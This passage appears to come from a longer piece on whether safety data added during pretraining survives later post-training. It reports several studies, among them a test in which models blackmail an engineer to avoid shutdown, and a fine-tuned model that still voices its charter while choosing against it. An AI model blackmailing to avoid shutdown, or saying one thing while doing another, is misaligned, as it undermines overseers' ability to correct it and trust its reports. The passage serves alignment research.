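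Putting refusals in the pretraining data replaces a late decision with a very early one. If a team finds at the end that these refusals have made the model too cautious, it can correct the model in post-training, but it can't remove the data without repeating months of work. It would also have to choose the data before knowing what the finished model can do, and therefore which requests are dangerous for it to answer.

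### Whether the effect survives post-training

Adding the data near the end of pretraining makes it easier for a team to change its mind. *Alignment Pretraining* compared early and late insertion in models with 6.9 billion parameters. The added text described AI systems making good choices in high-stakes situations, such as accepting a shutdown. The tests measured how often the model chose a bad action over a good one.

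Among base models, adding the text throughout training cut the rate from 45% to 9%. After all the models had the same SFT and DPO, and with a system prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rate was 34% for the ordinary model and still 9% for the one with the added text. Adding a much smaller amount only in the final billion tokens worked nearly as well after post-training (15.2%) as adding it throughout (13.2% in that comparison). The models with added text lost 2 to 4 points of general ability. The study didn't include RL, and it tested choices between two written actions, which is very different from refusing a real request.

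Anthropic has tested whether a similar effect survives RL. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) trained base models on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AI characters behaving well. In a test where a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The team then ran RL on several versions of a smaller Claude model. The versions trained on the documents continued to behave better than the one trained without them, and they kept improving.

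That RL was meant to make the models harmless, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) looked at what happens when later training doesn't. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, and trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens about a charter of rules for assigning crews fairly. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the fairest crew was also the cheapest. In later tests where the fairest and cheapest crews differed, the model chose the fairest 90% of the time.

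The researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones in which the assistant chose the cheap crew over the fair one, then repeated the fine-tuning. The resulting model chose the fair crew only 13% of the time. In Bianchi and colleagues' early experiments, safety examples making up about 3% of the data made a model much safer. A similar share of contradictory examples can evidently do a lot of damage, and a large developer's post-training data could contain that many by mistake.

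RL also weakened the effect when its rewards favoured neither motive. On another model, training on the charter raised the share of fair choices by 34 points when SFT followed, but by only 8 points when RL without reasoning followed. When the model reasoned first, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and still picked the cheaper crew. Baines and colleagues also cite a March 2026 OpenAI study by Korbak and colleagues, which found that such effects tended to disappear when models were trained to reason.

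Choosing crews is very different from refusing to help a poisoner, and most of these results come from a single training run. The closest evidence for refusals is the earlier experiment by Lu, Tang and Cavallaro. Safety text at the end of pretraining protected some refusals through DPO and RL, but the protection weakened as the models had more pretraining. Together, the studies suggest that early safety data helps most when post-training reinforces it. A team would still need good safety data and rewards on the final base model, and would probably have to search for the right mix.

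It would also have to test what the model does, as well as what it says. After training on the 2% of contradictory examples, Baines and colleagues' model could still explain the charter and still said it preferred following rules to making money. In ordinary conversation, it was almost indistinguishable from the version that chose the fair crew nine times out of ten.
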